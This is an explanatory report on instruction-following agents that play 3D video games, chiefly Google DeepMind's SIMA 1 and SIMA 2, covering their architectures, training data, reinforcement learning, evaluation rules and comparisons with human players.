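# General Embodied Agents in Virtual Worlds, 2024 to 2025: Doubled Success Rates and the Remaining Gap to Humans

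## Agents that follow instructions in virtual worlds

SIMA 2 is an AI agent from Google DeepMind that follows instructions in ordinary language to play 3D video games. It receives the screen image and responds with keystrokes and mouse movements, as a human player does. In tests that accompanied its announcement in November 2025, it completed 65% of its tasks, compared with 31% for its predecessor, SIMA 1, and about 71% for human players, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Google DeepMind’s SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act* (2025).

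These figures measure success on small tasks. A tester loads a saved position in a game and gives the player (agent or human) a written instruction, such as "gather wood", and a time limit. Software or human raters judge whether the player did what the instruction asked in time. An agent could therefore reach 65% without being able to finish any of the games. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), the figures cover games on which the agents had trained, and SIMA 1's 31% comes from a much harder set of tests than the one it originally faced.

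SIMA stands for Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent. The first version appeared in March 2024 with about 600 basic skills, such as "turn left" and "climb the ladder", and was trained on tasks that take about ten seconds (Google DeepMind, *A generalist AI agent for 3D virtual environments*, 2024). SIMA 2 is built around one of Google DeepMind's Gemini models and can converse about what it is doing. Zou (2026), in *Lumine 2*, describes a later agent with the same kind of interface that finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077, a large commercial role-playing game, in 23.7 hours.

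### The basic terms

An embodied agent perceives a physical or virtual world through a body or avatar and acts to change that world. Acting distinguishes it from an ordinary vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text and produces text. Such a model can describe a screenshot of the space-exploration game No Man's Sky, but it cannot walk over to an object to find out more. The SIMA Team's paper *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent, also called SIMA 2, that did this in the game. When a user pointed out some egg-shaped objects and asked what they were made of, the agent steered its avatar to one of them, used the on-screen text, and answered that they appeared to be plants containing carbon.

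SIMA 2 is also an instructable agent, meaning that it pursues whatever goal a user states in ordinary language instead of one fixed score. For example, it has to be able to follow either "open the map" or "gather wood" from the same spot in the survival game Valheim.

Two training methods recur in this field, behavioural cloning and reinforcement learning. Behavioural cloning trains a model to predict the actions that people took in recorded play. Given the frames of someone cutting down a tree in Valheim and the accompanying instruction, the model has to output the person's keystrokes and mouse movements. The model never attempts the task itself, so it cannot learn from its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning lets the agent attempt tasks and rewards the attempts that succeed. Each of SIMA 2's reinforcement learning tasks consisted of a starting position, an instruction and a function that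 checks the outcome. For wood-gathering, the function might look for the on-screen message that wood has entered the player's inventory.

A vision-language-action model is a pretrained vision and language model further trained to output actions. Such models are appealing because knowledge from text and images carries over into behaviour. SIMA 2, one such model, showed this in The Gunk, a story-driven adventure game in which the player cleans up a planet with a handheld suction tool. None of the training games contained this tool, but SIMA 2 inferred from the words "absorb" and "hold" on the screen that it should keep the left mouse button pressed.

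The Gunk, ASKA and Minecraft were held-out environments, meaning that the agent received no action training in them before its developers tested it there. ASKA, a Viking village-building game, became available to the public only in June 2024. Held-out games could still appear in Gemini's other training data. There is a lot of material about Minecraft online, and the SIMA Team chose it partly to see how far Gemini's existing knowledge of the game would help.

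A world model is a neural network that generates the next view of a world in response to an action, so it can serve as a simulator. For example, a world model of Minecraft takes the current frame and a press of the forward key and draws what the player would see after stepping forward, without running Minecraft. Google DeepMind's Genie models do this for scenes that a user describes in a sentence or supplies as a picture. The company placed SIMA 2 in worlds generated by Genie 3. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced the current version, which adds sound and more advanced physics.

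### Why researchers use commercial games

Robots, the obvious alternative to games, are expensive, slow to collect data with, hard to test in more than a few settings, and liable to break things. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024), the paper on SIMA 1, gives the example of an agent crashing a spaceship in a game, after which the researchers can restart the game.

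Research simulators are as safe as commercial games, but they tend to be narrow. A commercial game can put hundreds of objects in one scene, allow many interactions with them, and keep running while the agent computes its next move. SIMA 1 was trained and tested on nine such games from eight studios. In one, the player digs for gold and builds a mining base, and in another, the player is a goat that causes chaos under exaggerated physics. All nine also require the player to use menus, which most simulated kitchens and living rooms lack.

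Human play also provides training data. People already play these games with a keyboard and mouse, and because the agent uses the same controls, it can be trained directly on recordings of their play through behavioural cloning. Google DeepMind had pairs of people play together, one watching and giving instructions while the other carried them out. It had others play freely and afterwards write down the instructions that would have led to what they did. The shared interface also makes it easier to add a new game, since nobody has to design new sensors or controls for it.

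Commercial games have two drawbacks that research simulators avoid. Each running copy occupies a graphics processor, which rules out the hundreds or thousands of parallel copies common in reinforcement learning. The games also have no built-in way to check whether a player has carried out an arbitrary instruction, so the researchers had to build their own ways of judging success. For that reason, the SIMA project also used several purpose-built environments in which software can read the exact position of every object.

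The choice of games is also a limitation. The description "many 3D games" is accurate, but the games are of a fairly particular kind. Abi Raad and colleagues sought open-world and sandbox titles with a first-person or over-the-shoulder view and no extreme violence, and they used only single-player interactions.

### Playing from the screen and playing from the game's data

A program can also play a game without interpreting images, because many games expose internal state, such as the player's coordinates and inventory, that the program can read directly. Both approaches produce headlines about AI playing Minecraft, and the results are easy to confuse.

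In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (October 2026) gave four agents the single goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final monster. The team succeeded in 27 hours and 14 minutes, after 605 deaths. To play, the agents wrote 2,783 short JavaScript programs for Mineflayer, a software library that supplies position, health, inventory and surroundings as text and can walk a character to a given point by itself. One program might send the character to certain coordinates and have it mine every iron ore within 16 blocks. The agents received no images and pressed no keys. Between attempts at the dragon, they also looked up the number of its current behaviour phase, which a human player never sees.

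For an agent like SIMA 2, "mine the iron" is a different problem, because it has to recognise ore among other blocks, turn the camera towards it, walk up without falling into a hole and hold down the mouse button for long enough. The October run provides strong evidence about planning and teamwork over more than a day but hardly any about seeing and moving, because its agents played through programs and not through a screen and keyboard, as Faldor and colleagues note.

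Agents that read a game's internal state and agents that work from the screen suit different purposes. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) presents Buddy, an agent that mainly reads internal state and can request a screenshot when it needs one. Developers can assemble Buddy from existing components, even for an unreleased game, whereas an agent such as Lumine depends on a specially trained control model. According to the same paper, however, the screen-based agent is better at testing combat that depends on timing and fast reactions. Screen-based agents are also more relevant to general embodied competence, because an agent in a real kitchen would not be given the coordinates of the cups.

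### From high scores to instructions

DeepMind's first well-known game player, the Deep Q-Network, learned 49 Atari games from raw pixels with no engineering specific to any of them. The company described it in *Nature* in 2015. The games, such as Pong and Breakout, were two-dimensional, and each had a running score that reinforcement learning could maximize. Later systems took on harder games one at a time. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, according to *From Atari to EVE Online*, a DeepMind retrospective (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026).

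Minecraft broke this pattern because players can do almost anything in it, and it has no score to show which actions are worthwhile. In 2022, Video PreTraining learned keyboard and mouse control from online gameplay videos. The videos didn't record which keys the players pressed, so a second model estimated the keystrokes, and the system trained on those estimates. It could then craft diamond tools, which requires a long sequence of earlier steps. In 2023, another agent, STEVE-1, followed short written instructions in Minecraft. SIMA 1 was meant to combine these abilities in one agent that could follow any instruction in many 3D worlds.

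Following instructions is a different problem from maximising a score, and comparing scores would miss the difference. A score-maximising agent trains for a single objective. Moufarek and Bolton write that DeepMind's earlier systems had shown that AI could master any game "given a clear objective and enough training". AlphaStar could beat nearly every human at StarCraft II, but it had no way to take instructions from a user. An instructable agent has to work out its objective from a sentence, connect the words to things on the screen, and switch goals when the user gives a new one.

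An experiment with SIMA 1 shows how much the agent depends on language instructions. Google DeepMind trained and tested a version of the agent without any language. It still behaved sensibly in a way, but aimlessly. For example, it would gather resources, as players often do, when the task was to walk somewhere. On the instruction-following tasks, it reached only about a third of the performance of agents specialised in a single environment. The success rates of SIMA 1 and SIMA 2 measure how well the agents follow instructions, not how plausibly they play.

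### Moravec's paradox

These modest-sounding tasks attract attention because of an observation the roboticist Hans Moravec made in 1988. Computers could already match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but the perception and mobility of a one-year-old child remained difficult or impossible for them. The usual explanation is that seeing and moving evolved over many millions of years and work below the level of awareness, so people underestimate how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and people find it hard because they are not very good at it.

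Both SIMA papers cite Moravec, and the second reports how ordinary Gemini models, without any training on gameplay, performed on the automatically scored part of its tests. The small Flash-Lite model succeeded on 3.2% of tasks and the larger Pro model on 7.0%, despite considerable effort to find prompts that would help. These models could write programs and answer graduate-level science questions, and their training had surely covered what an axe and a tree are. SIMA 2 is the same Flash-Lite model after further training on gameplay, so most of its improvement over 3.2% comes from practice at acting.

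It is unclear how far Moravec's paradox holds as a general rule. According to *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, if it did hold, one could predict which AI capabilities are coming next just by asking how hard they are for humans. Recent results do not fit this rule neatly. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* reported a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid by writing and running code. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt, and most played a full melody on a toy piano in most attempts. Yet only five dishes in 90 attempts ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Walking and piano-playing are also physical skills, so the models' failures cannot be explained simply by the tasks being physical. The difference may have more to do with contact,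 since a shirt changes shape in the hand while piano keys stay in place.

The old difficulty of low-level control seems to be easing in games. Zou concludes from the failures of Lumine 2 that it is no longer the main bottleneck, and that memory and learning during play now matter more. But a game tests only part of what Moravec had in mind, because when a player presses the forward key, the game engine moves the legs and keeps the avatar upright. Frederic Besse, a research engineer on the SIMA project, told reporters in 2025 that a robot needs both a high-level understanding of the world and its task, and control of physical parts such as joints and wheels. An agent with a keyboard gets plenty of practice at understanding the world and its task, but its practice at control is limited to aiming, steering and timing, and doesn't include physical skills such as gripping a plate.

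## How SIMA 1 and SIMA 2 turn images and instructions into actions

Suppose an avatar in Valheim is standing a few steps from a tree with an axe in its hand, and a user types "chop down the tree". SIMA 1 and SIMA 2 both receive that sentence and the screen image, and both have to produce much the same keyboard and mouse input. They must turn the camera until the trunk is centered, hold the forward key, release it within reach of the tree, and click until the tree falls. Internally, the two agents have little in common. SIMA 1 combines several neural networks, the last of which only chooses actions, while SIMA 2 is a single language model that writes its key presses as text.

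### SIMA 1 from screen image to key press

In SIMA 1, two pretrained vision models process the screen image. SPARC learned from captioned pictures to match small parts of an image with particular words, which should help the agent tell a tree from the boulder beside it. Phenaki, a video model, learned to predict the next frames. SIMA 1 uses only Phenaki's internal state, not its predicted frames. That state is informative because a network can't predict video well without tracking what is moving where. Abi Raad and colleagues fine-tuned both models on gameplay after finding in early experiments that the two had complementary benefits.

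SIMA 1's language encoder was a network that turned instructions into numbers the rest of the agent could use. According to the later paper *SIMA 2*, because this encoder had no pretraining, SIMA 1 could follow instructions only within the vocabulary of its gameplay recordings. If the people who labelled the recordings had often written "chop down" but never "fell", the agent could not have followed the instruction "fell the tree".

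SIMA 1 also needs memory, since the tree may leave the screen while the avatar walks around a rock. A Transformer-XL, a network for long sequences, provides this memory by storing its internal states from earlier moments and using them when it processes a new one. Further networks, also trained from scratch, combine the image features, the instruction and the memory into one description of the current situation. A final network, called the policy, uses this description to produce keyboard and mouse actions in sequences of eight. In the tree example, one sequence might hold the forward key throughout while moving the mouse slightly left.

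The game keeps running while the agent computes, so each action arrives a little late. Abi Raad and colleagues accounted for this delay in training by pairing each frame with the actions the human player took slightly later. The agent thus learned to choose actions for the moment they would arrive.

SIMA 1 learned to act through behavioural cloning, with the extra objective of predicting whether the goal was complete. The researchers measured how much probability an agent gave to the actions that people had taken in recordings outside its training data. Beyond the most basic skills, this was at best weakly related to how well the agent did when it played, which points to a weakness of the method. A likely reason is that small errors add up. An agent that drifts to the left of a tree and swings at the air is soon in a position that competent players rarely get into, so the recordings contain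 few examples of how to recover.

SIMA 1 is usually limited to tasks that take about ten seconds or less, such as chopping down a nearby tree. A user who wanted it to find an axe, walk to a forest and bring back wood would have to give those steps one at a time. Abi Raad and colleagues preferred short tasks because an agent can reuse them in other settings. For example, "go to the tree" is useful whether the player wants wood or shade.

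### Classifier-free guidance

An agent that imitates people can do fairly well by ignoring the instruction and doing what players usually do in the scene it sees. Classifier-free guidance counteracts this tendency while the agent is running. Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans proposed the method in 2022 to make image generators follow their text prompts more closely, and STEVE-1, a Minecraft agent, used it before SIMA 1 did.

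The agent computes its preferences among actions twice, once with the instruction and once without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

π(guided) = π(image, language) + λ[π(image, language) − π(image, none)]

Here π stands for the policy's logits, the raw scores for possible actions before conversion into probabilities. The number λ sets the amount of exaggeration. When λ = 0, the formula leaves the agent's ordinary scores unchanged.

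In an invented example, a path leads past the tree and players at this spot usually walk on. Swinging the axe has a logit of 0.2 without an instruction and 1.0 with "chop down the tree". If λ is 1.5, guidance raises the logit to 1.0 + 1.5 × (1.0 − 0.2) = 2.2. The logit for walking on falls from 1.3 without the instruction to 0.9 with it, and guidance lowers it to 0.9 + 1.5 × (0.9 − 1.3) = 0.3. If these were the only two actions, the chance of swinging the axe would be 25% without the instruction, 52% with it and 87% with guidance.

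Abi Raad and colleagues tested guidance in three of their research environments. The agent did noticeably worse without guidance, but still significantly better than a version that had never received any language. Guidance can only strengthen a connection between words and actions that the agent has already learned. If the instruction made no difference to the logits, the bracket in the formula would be zero, and guidance would have no effect whatever the value of λ.

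### What SIMA 1 gained from language, pretraining and many games

Abi Raad and colleagues ran ablations to find out which parts of SIMA 1 mattered, removing one part at a time and comparing the resulting agents in seven environments. They trained the full agent three times from different random starting points but each reduced version only once, so small differences in the results mean little.

Removing language lowered performance the most. On a set of No Man's Sky tasks, the full agent succeeded 34% of the time and the version without language 11%. The researchers had tried to choose starting positions that allow several different instructions, because an agent can guess what to do if a scene contains only a carrot, a knife and a cutting board. Even so, an agent without language can complete some instructions by accident, by doing what players often do.

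The benefit of pretraining was less uniform. To measure it, the researchers replaced SPARC and Phenaki with a standard image network trained from scratch. The full agent was clearly better overall, but the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in only four of the seven environments. The researchers used a different kind of network because SPARC and Phenaki had performed poorly in early experiments that trained them from scratch along with the agent. Some of the difference may therefore come from the change of network rather than from pretraining.

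The agent trained on many environments, including Valheim, No Man's Sky and a simulated playhouse, outperformed specialists, which received action training in only one environment. It did 67% better than the specialists on average, and significantly better in each of the seven environments. This was true even in Goat Simulator 3, where the researchers helped the specialist. They had little data for that game, so they tested the specialist at regular intervals during training and used its best version.

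The specialists had the same pretrained vision models as the general agent, so the general agent's advantage must have come from action training in other environments. Presumably, walking up to an object and clicking on it is similar enough across games that practice in one carries over to others. However, the general agent also trained on far more gameplay than any specialist, so the experiment can't show whether the variety of games or the amount of play made the difference.

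### SIMA 2 from screen image to key press

SIMA 2 replaces SIMA 1's separate networks with the Gemini Flash-Lite model. Digital Watch's *Embodied AI steps forward with DeepMind’s SIMA 2 research preview* identifies the version as Gemini 2.5. The SIMA Team chose this model over the more capable Gemini Pro because an agent in a running game has to respond quickly.

SIMA 2 periodically receives the latest frame from the game, at 720p resolution, and adds it to a running history that also contains the user's messages and everything the agent has written. It then continues this history with more text. Part of the new text follows a fixed format, which a simple program translates into key presses, clicks and mouse movements. The rest can be a message to the user or internal reasoning. The agent can press 96 different keys and move the mouse by set amounts in any direction.

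If a user tells SIMA 2 to "chop down the tree", it might write a line of reasoning about which tree is closest, tell the user it is on its way, and then output a short series of actions that turn and move the avatar. At every step, the agent itself chooses whether to produce reasoning, dialogue, actions or some combination.

The main advantage of this design is that the agent writes its reasoning and actions in the same text, so its reasoning can affect what it does next. In one SIMA Team demonstration, a user asked SIMA 2 to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato. SIMA 2 wrote that this meant the red house down the street, then went there. SIMA 1 could not have reasoned this way because it could not produce text.

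SIMA 2 also accepts instructions that SIMA 1 could not process. It chops down a tree when given an axe emoji followed by a tree emoji, or a rough sketch of a tree with a request to find such an object and interact with it appropriately. It can follow directions with several steps, such as going up to the second floor, turning left into a particular room and fetching a headset from the end of the hall. It also follows instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all of its gameplay training was in English, so this ability very likely comes from Gemini's pretraining. These are individual demonstrations, and the SIMA Team doesn't report how often such instructions succeed.

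The agent's need for speed also limits its memory. SIMA 2's context window, the amount of text and images it can take into account at once, is short, so it soon loses track of what happened earlier. To get around this, the SIMA Team tried having Gemini Pro periodically look at the recent video and send SIMA 2 its next instruction. Gemini Pro also writes a summary for itself to use the next time, which serves as a longer memory.

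Given a diagram of how to build a campfire, Gemini Pro and SIMA 2 together collected wood and stone, opened the build menu and placed the fire. In another demonstration, the user told the pair to do the opposite of every later instruction, and they did so for a whole series of instructions. In this arrangement, SIMA 2 carries out short instructions such as "chop down the tree", roughly as SIMA 1 did, while Gemini Pro works out the next short instruction in place of the user.

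### How Google DeepMind trained SIMA 2

Training began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model learns to reproduce example outputs. For gameplay, this amounts to behavioural cloning. The examples included human play, a smaller set of recordings with added reasoning, and ordinary Gemini training data without gameplay. Reinforcement learning followed.

Most of the gameplay data consists of recordings of human play. As with SIMA 1, some came from pairs of players and others from people who labelled their own play afterwards. Labels written afterwards may not match what the player was trying to do. For example, a player on the way to a lake may cut down a tree that blocks the path and later label that stretch "chop down the tree", which is accurate but isn't the goal the player was pursuing. The recordings of pairs avoid this problem because one player (the "setter") always gives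 the instruction before the other (the "solver") acts.

The SIMA Team also recorded people attempting set tasks, such as "craft a stone axe", from saved positions. It filtered out low-quality play, cut most recordings into short clips with one instruction each, and used Gemini models to write additional labels.

An agent can learn control from recordings of human play, but these contain no reasoning because players don't usually write down why they act. To add it, the SIMA Team made what it calls bridge data. It selected a relatively small number of good recordings and had Gemini Pro write reasoning and dialogue for them, consistent with what was visible from the avatar's position. Some examples show the correction of a mistake or a series of instructions. Others include moments when the player does nothing, so that the agent would learn to stay still once a task is done.

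The reasoning in the bridge data is a plausible reconstruction, because Gemini Pro had no access to the player's thoughts. An experienced player may even chop down a tree without thinking about it. SIMA 2's explanations of its behaviour therefore imitate ones that another model wrote after the event, and may or may not reflect how SIMA 2 arrived at its key presses. In the tomato example, the written reasoning seems to have helped the agent choose the right house. The obvious way to check would be to switch the reasoning off, but the SIMA Team doesn't report how the agent performs without it.

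The SIMA Team included ordinary Gemini data to prevent forgetting. A neural network that trains only on new material tends to lose earlier abilities, and keystrokes from Valheim are very unlike the text and images Gemini had trained on. The team describes the mixture as crucial for preserving vision, dialogue and reasoning, but the paper gives neither the proportions of the mixture nor results for an agent trained without it.

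For reinforcement learning, the SIMA Team needed many tasks whose outcomes software could check. Contractors explored the games from random starting positions and suggested things a player could do from there. The team found more tasks by running its checking software on recordings of human play. For example, if the software detected that a player had just obtained wood, the team could make obtaining wood the goal and use a nearby saved position as the start. The team discarded tasks that a person could not finish within the time limit. The agent earned rewards for completing tasks and for correctly answering questions about the scene.

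Practice can teach the agent what behavioural cloning leaves out, such as how to correct a mistake. An avatar that stops to the left of a tree and swings at nothing earns no reward, so over many attempts, training reinforces the actions that bring it back to the trunk. On some tasks, the SIMA Team gave extra rewards to make the agent follow instructions more closely. Classifier-free guidance had the same aim in SIMA 1, but the SIMA 2 paper doesn't mention it. All of this practice took place in the ten training environments. In separate experiments, SIMA 2 practised tasks that Gemini invented and scored.

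### Gemini's abilities before and after action training

From the low scores of the ordinary Gemini models (3.2% for Flash-Lite and 7.0% for Pro), the SIMA Team concluded that models don't learn to act competently from pretraining on language and images, and need to learn it separately. This was a reasonable conclusion about the models of 2025, but the scores combine several kinds of failure that the paper doesn't separate. A model might not recognise the tree, might misjudge how far a mouse movement will turn the camera, or might write its actions in a form that the software can't read. The SIMA Team worked hard on prompts to get the right format, which suggests that formatting was an obstacle. The scores also don't show what newer models could do with a keyboard and mouse. The Gemini 4 Argon agents that Faldor and colleagues tested in October 2026 evidently understood Minecraft well enough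 to beat it, but they played by writing programs instead of using a keyboard and mouse.

Learning to act also weakened some of Gemini's other abilities. The SIMA Team compared SIMA 2 with the original Flash-Lite model on LiveCodeBench, a programming test; problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME); and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The table shows each change as a percentage of the original model's score.

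| Test | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| AIME (mathematics) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

The paper describes these losses as "only a minor regression". That is fair compared with what other researchers had found, which was that training only on actions could destroy a model's ability to hold a conversation. SIMA 2 kept most of its performance on all three tests, and "minor" is a defensible description of its loss in coding.

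Calling the loss minor is too generous for mathematics and science. The percentages are relative, so their meaning depends on the original scores, which the paper doesn't give. Suppose Flash-Lite had answered 65% of the science questions correctly. A 19.5% loss would bring it down to about 52%. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would give 25%. The model would therefore have lost nearly a third of its lead over guessing, which few developers would call minor if it happened between two versions of a chatbot.

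After reinforcement learning, the coding loss doubled and the science loss grew somewhat, while mathematics partly recovered. The SIMA Team writes that reinforcement learning caused no significant further loss, but these results are more mixed. The mathematics recovery may not be real, since each AIME exam has only 15 questions and a few answers can move the score a lot. The paper gives no error ranges that would help settle this.

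It is also unclear how much these losses matter for an agent. Competition mathematics has little bearing on tasks such as chopping down trees, and the SIMA Team did not publish before-and-after scores for abilities that a game does require, such as understanding a scene. Still, the results weaken one of the paper's broader claims, that an agent can become highly competent at acting without losing general intelligence, because SIMA 2 did lose some. A different mixture of training data might have reduced the losses, but the paper reports results for only one mixture.

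### Which change produced the gain?

SIMA 2's success rate is about twice SIMA 1's. If the improvement came mostly from Gemini, each better Gemini model should yield a better agent with little extra work, but if it came mostly from gameplay recordings and practice, further progress will depend on more of both.

Google DeepMind's announcement, *SIMA 2*, credits Gemini with making the agent more reliable and better at generalising. Digital Watch goes further and attributes the doubled performance to Gemini. Neither SIMA paper contains an experiment that could support such an attribution, because the model, the data and the training method all changed together. The table lists, for each possible cause, the closest available test and a test that would have isolated it.

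| Possible cause | Closest available test | Missing test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini as the base model | Gemini without action training, which scored 3.2% | SIMA 1's networks with SIMA 2's data and training |
| Added reasoning and dialogue | None | SIMA 2 without the bridge data |
| More games and recordings | SIMA 1 against its one-environment specialists | SIMA 2 with only SIMA 1's recordings |
| Reinforcement learning | Coding, mathematics and science scores before and after it | Game scores before and after it |

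The SIMA Team doesn't report how well the agent played before reinforcement learning. Of the missing tests, this would have been the easiest to run, because the team already had that version of the agent and reports its scores in coding, mathematics and science.

The two agents may also have trained on different games. In 2024, the main SIMA 1 agent had no action training in Hydroneer or Wobbly Life, and Space Engineers was added to the project later. These are three of the ten environments SIMA 2 trained on. The SIMA 2 paper doesn't state whether SIMA 1 received further training before the new comparison. If it did not, some of its low score reflects unfamiliar games, and SIMA 2's design accounts for less of the improvement than it appears to.

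Gemini's pretraining alone can't explain SIMA 2's gain over SIMA 1, because Gemini completes almost none of the tasks without action training. The success rate also roughly doubled on tasks that human raters judged, so SIMA 2 didn't merely learn to satisfy the checking software during reinforcement learning. Gemini almost certainly explains why SIMA 2 can follow instructions in emojis and French. It probably also helps SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 in games that SIMA 2 hasn't trained on, though the comparison with SIMA 1's specialists suggests that broader gameplay training may contribute too.

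The case for crediting Gemini is weaker when the instruction is in plain English and the game is familiar. SIMA 1 had trained on many short instructions like "chop down the tree", so when it failed at one, the wording was probably not the main problem. Aiming, judging distance and clicking until the tree falls are skills an agent can improve through practice, and practice can have large effects. In ASKA, SIMA 2 at first succeeded on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After repeated rounds of practice it succeeded on all of them, as judged by Gemini. Reinforcement learning may therefore account for a good part of the doubled success rate, but without game scores from before that stage, nobody outside Google DeepMind can tell how much.

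## How task success and human performance are measured

The success rates in the SIMA papers depend on the rules for judging an attempt, and Google DeepMind made those rules stricter between 2024 and 2025. Human players took the same tests, and their results also depend on the rules, especially the time limit.

### Three ways to judge an attempt

The most exact method is to read the true state of the world, which is possible in research environments such as Playhouse, a simulated house. For the instruction "lift the green cube", a program can check whether the cube's height exceeds a threshold. Abi Raad and colleagues also used these environments to rule out lucky successes. Many of their tasks included distractor objects, and an agent that grabbed a blue cube, for example, failed immediately, even if it would have gone on to lift the green one.

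Somebody still has to turn the instruction into numbers. In *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, an earlier DeepMind study in Playhouse, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) point out that a check for "lift" needs an exact height, which may depend on the object. An agent could raise the cube to just under that height and fail, although anyone watching would agree that it had lifted the cube. Other instructions, such as "make a pile of rocks to mark this spot", may not correspond to anything the environment records.

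In commercial games, a program checks for task success by examining the screen. It uses optical character recognition, which finds and reads text in an image, to detect messages such as Valheim's notice of new wood in the inventory. Other checks look at the colour of certain pixels or the keys the agent pressed. In 2024, the researchers relied on text detection mainly in No Man's Sky and Valheim, which both display a lot of text. By 2025, they had written screen checks for eight commercial games.

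Screen checks miss events that trigger no on-screen message, such as the player walking once around a hut in Valheim. They can also fail to distinguish deliberate success from accidental success, so an agent that happens to pick up some wood on its way somewhere else could pass.

When a program can't easily check whether a task succeeded, people judge a video of the attempt. One such task in 2024 was "take the pitchfork from the person shoveling hay", where the judge has to see which character is shoveling. The judges that year had each played the game for at least 16 hours. Typically five people rated each video, and the SIMA 2 tests also used five independent ratings. Neither paper states how the five ratings were combined into one verdict, though a majority vote would be the obvious method.

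Human judgement covers the widest range of tasks, but it is slow and expensive, and judges make mistakes. When Abramson and colleagues gave their raters videos with known outcomes, the raters were right close to 90% of the time. If five such raters made their mistakes independently, their majority vote would be right about 99% of the time.

Some mistakes aren't independent, however. The same researchers reviewed 100 human attempts that raters had marked as failures, and traced 41 of them to the rater instead of the player. The rater had mistakenly marked a success as a failure in 11 cases, and had been too strict in 15, for instance by penalising an unnecessary chat message. Another 15 were ambiguous, often because people disagree about what counts as pink. Adding four more raters will usually correct a slip, but may not correct a judgement they all share, such as which colours count as pink.

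Letting people play with the agent and judge it as they go is even slower, and people tend to give easier instructions to weaker agents, which inflates those agents' scores. Abramson and colleagues therefore treated live judgements as the standard and tested which faster method ranked a set of agents most similarly. On a scale where 1 means an identical ranking, ratings of recorded attempts scored 0.81, scripted checks 0.64, and a measure of how well the agents predicted people's recorded actions 0.46.

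Those results come from one environment and an older family of agents, but they are a reason not to rely on automatic scores alone. The paper *SIMA 2* reports automatically judged and human-judged tasks separately, so readers can see whether the two kinds of score agree.

### The 2024 test set

SIMA 1 was originally tested on 1,485 tasks in seven environments, three built for research and four commercial games. To choose tasks for human judges, Abi Raad and colleagues started from a list of common English verbs and added verbs that had come up in play. The tasks ranged from "turn left" to comparing the crafting costs of antimatter and antimatter housing, two items in No Man's Sky.

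The researchers sorted the tasks into nine skill categories, including navigation, resource gathering and object management. Each task counted towards only one category, even if it needed several skills. Crafting an axe, for example, often requires finding the right menu first, so an agent that can't use menus will also score poorly on crafting. The scores for individual skills are therefore less precise than they appear. In the commercial games, each trained copy of the agent attempted each task only once, which is enough to estimate an average over many tasks but gives little information about any single task.

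The researchers told the human judges to fail any attempt that began with irrelevant actions, even if the agent then carried out the instruction. The rule filters out some accidental successes by agents that ignore their instructions.

Human players were also marked as failing. In a separate test in No Man's Sky, judges who didn't know they were watching humans passed experienced players on only 60% of the tasks. Some failures seem to have come from unnecessary steps before the task itself. One player, told to "recharge the mining beam", first opened the starship menu. Another, told to "mine oxygen", entered analysis mode after scanning. A program that only checked for a message about oxygen would have passed the second player as soon as the oxygen arrived. Some of the 40% failure rate therefore reflects the judges' strictness more than the players' ability to do the tasks.

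### SIMA Evaluation Suite 2.0

For SIMA 2, the team made the tests harder and added games, including Hydroneer, Wobbly Life and Space Engineers. It often increased the number of screen-checked tasks tenfold or more. It also changed what counts as success in three ways.

Where it makes sense for the task, the right text must now stay on the screen for several seconds for an attempt to pass. Previously, an attempt passed as soon as the software detected the right words. In a hypothetical example, an agent in No Man's Sky has ten seconds to "open the exosuit menu", and the text must stay visible for three seconds.

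| Time | What happens | 2024 rule (first detection) | 2025 rule (persistence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | The agent opens the menu and its title appears | Success | Clock starts |
| 1.8 s | The agent closes the menu and walks away | Still a success | Clock stops at 0.8 s |
| 10.0 s | Time runs out with the menu closed | Success | Failure |

The agent behaves the same way in both columns, but the older rule measures only whether it can open the menu, while the 2025 rule also measures whether it recognises that it has finished. The 2025 verdict is probably closer to a user's judgement, since someone who asks for a menu usually wants to look at it.

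Some tasks also limit how many actions the agent may take after completing them. This suits instructions such as "gather wood", where the game's message disappears by itself, so requiring it to persist would make little sense. Under such a limit, an agent that collects the wood and then keeps chopping at the next tree would fail.

The suite also contains many more chains of instructions, in which the agent receives each new instruction after completing the previous one. A chain counts as a success only if every step succeeds, so success rates fall quickly as chains get longer. If an agent completes 80% of single steps, and success on one step doesn't affect the next, it will complete only about half of three-step chains.

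These changes explain why SIMA 1 scores lower on the new suite, but the SIMA Team doesn't report how much each contributed. It could have measured this by scoring SIMA 1's old tasks under the new rules. The rules about stopping may also favour SIMA 2 somewhat, because its training included examples of staying still once a task is done, and the paper on SIMA 1 mentions nothing similar. Stopping more reliably would be a real improvement, since an agent that wanders off after one instruction starts the next from a worse position, but it would not mean that SIMA 2 is better at tasks such as chopping wood or opening menus.

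For the same reasons, scores published in 2024 and 2025 aren't directly comparable. SIMA 1's 34% in the 2024 human comparison comes from a small group of No Man's Sky tasks chosen for comparing it with people. Its 31% in the 2025 announcement, *SIMA 2*, comes from a larger and harder set spread over many games, so the lower score doesn't show that the agent got worse. The rise in human scores, from 60% in 2024 to about 71% in 2025, doesn't show that people got better at games either. Readers can instead compare how SIMA 1, SIMA 2 and human players did on the 2025 tasks.

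### Who the human players were

For the games SIMA 2 had trained on, the human baseline comes from experienced players who had already played those games while producing training data for the project. SIMA 2 had probably learned partly from their recordings.

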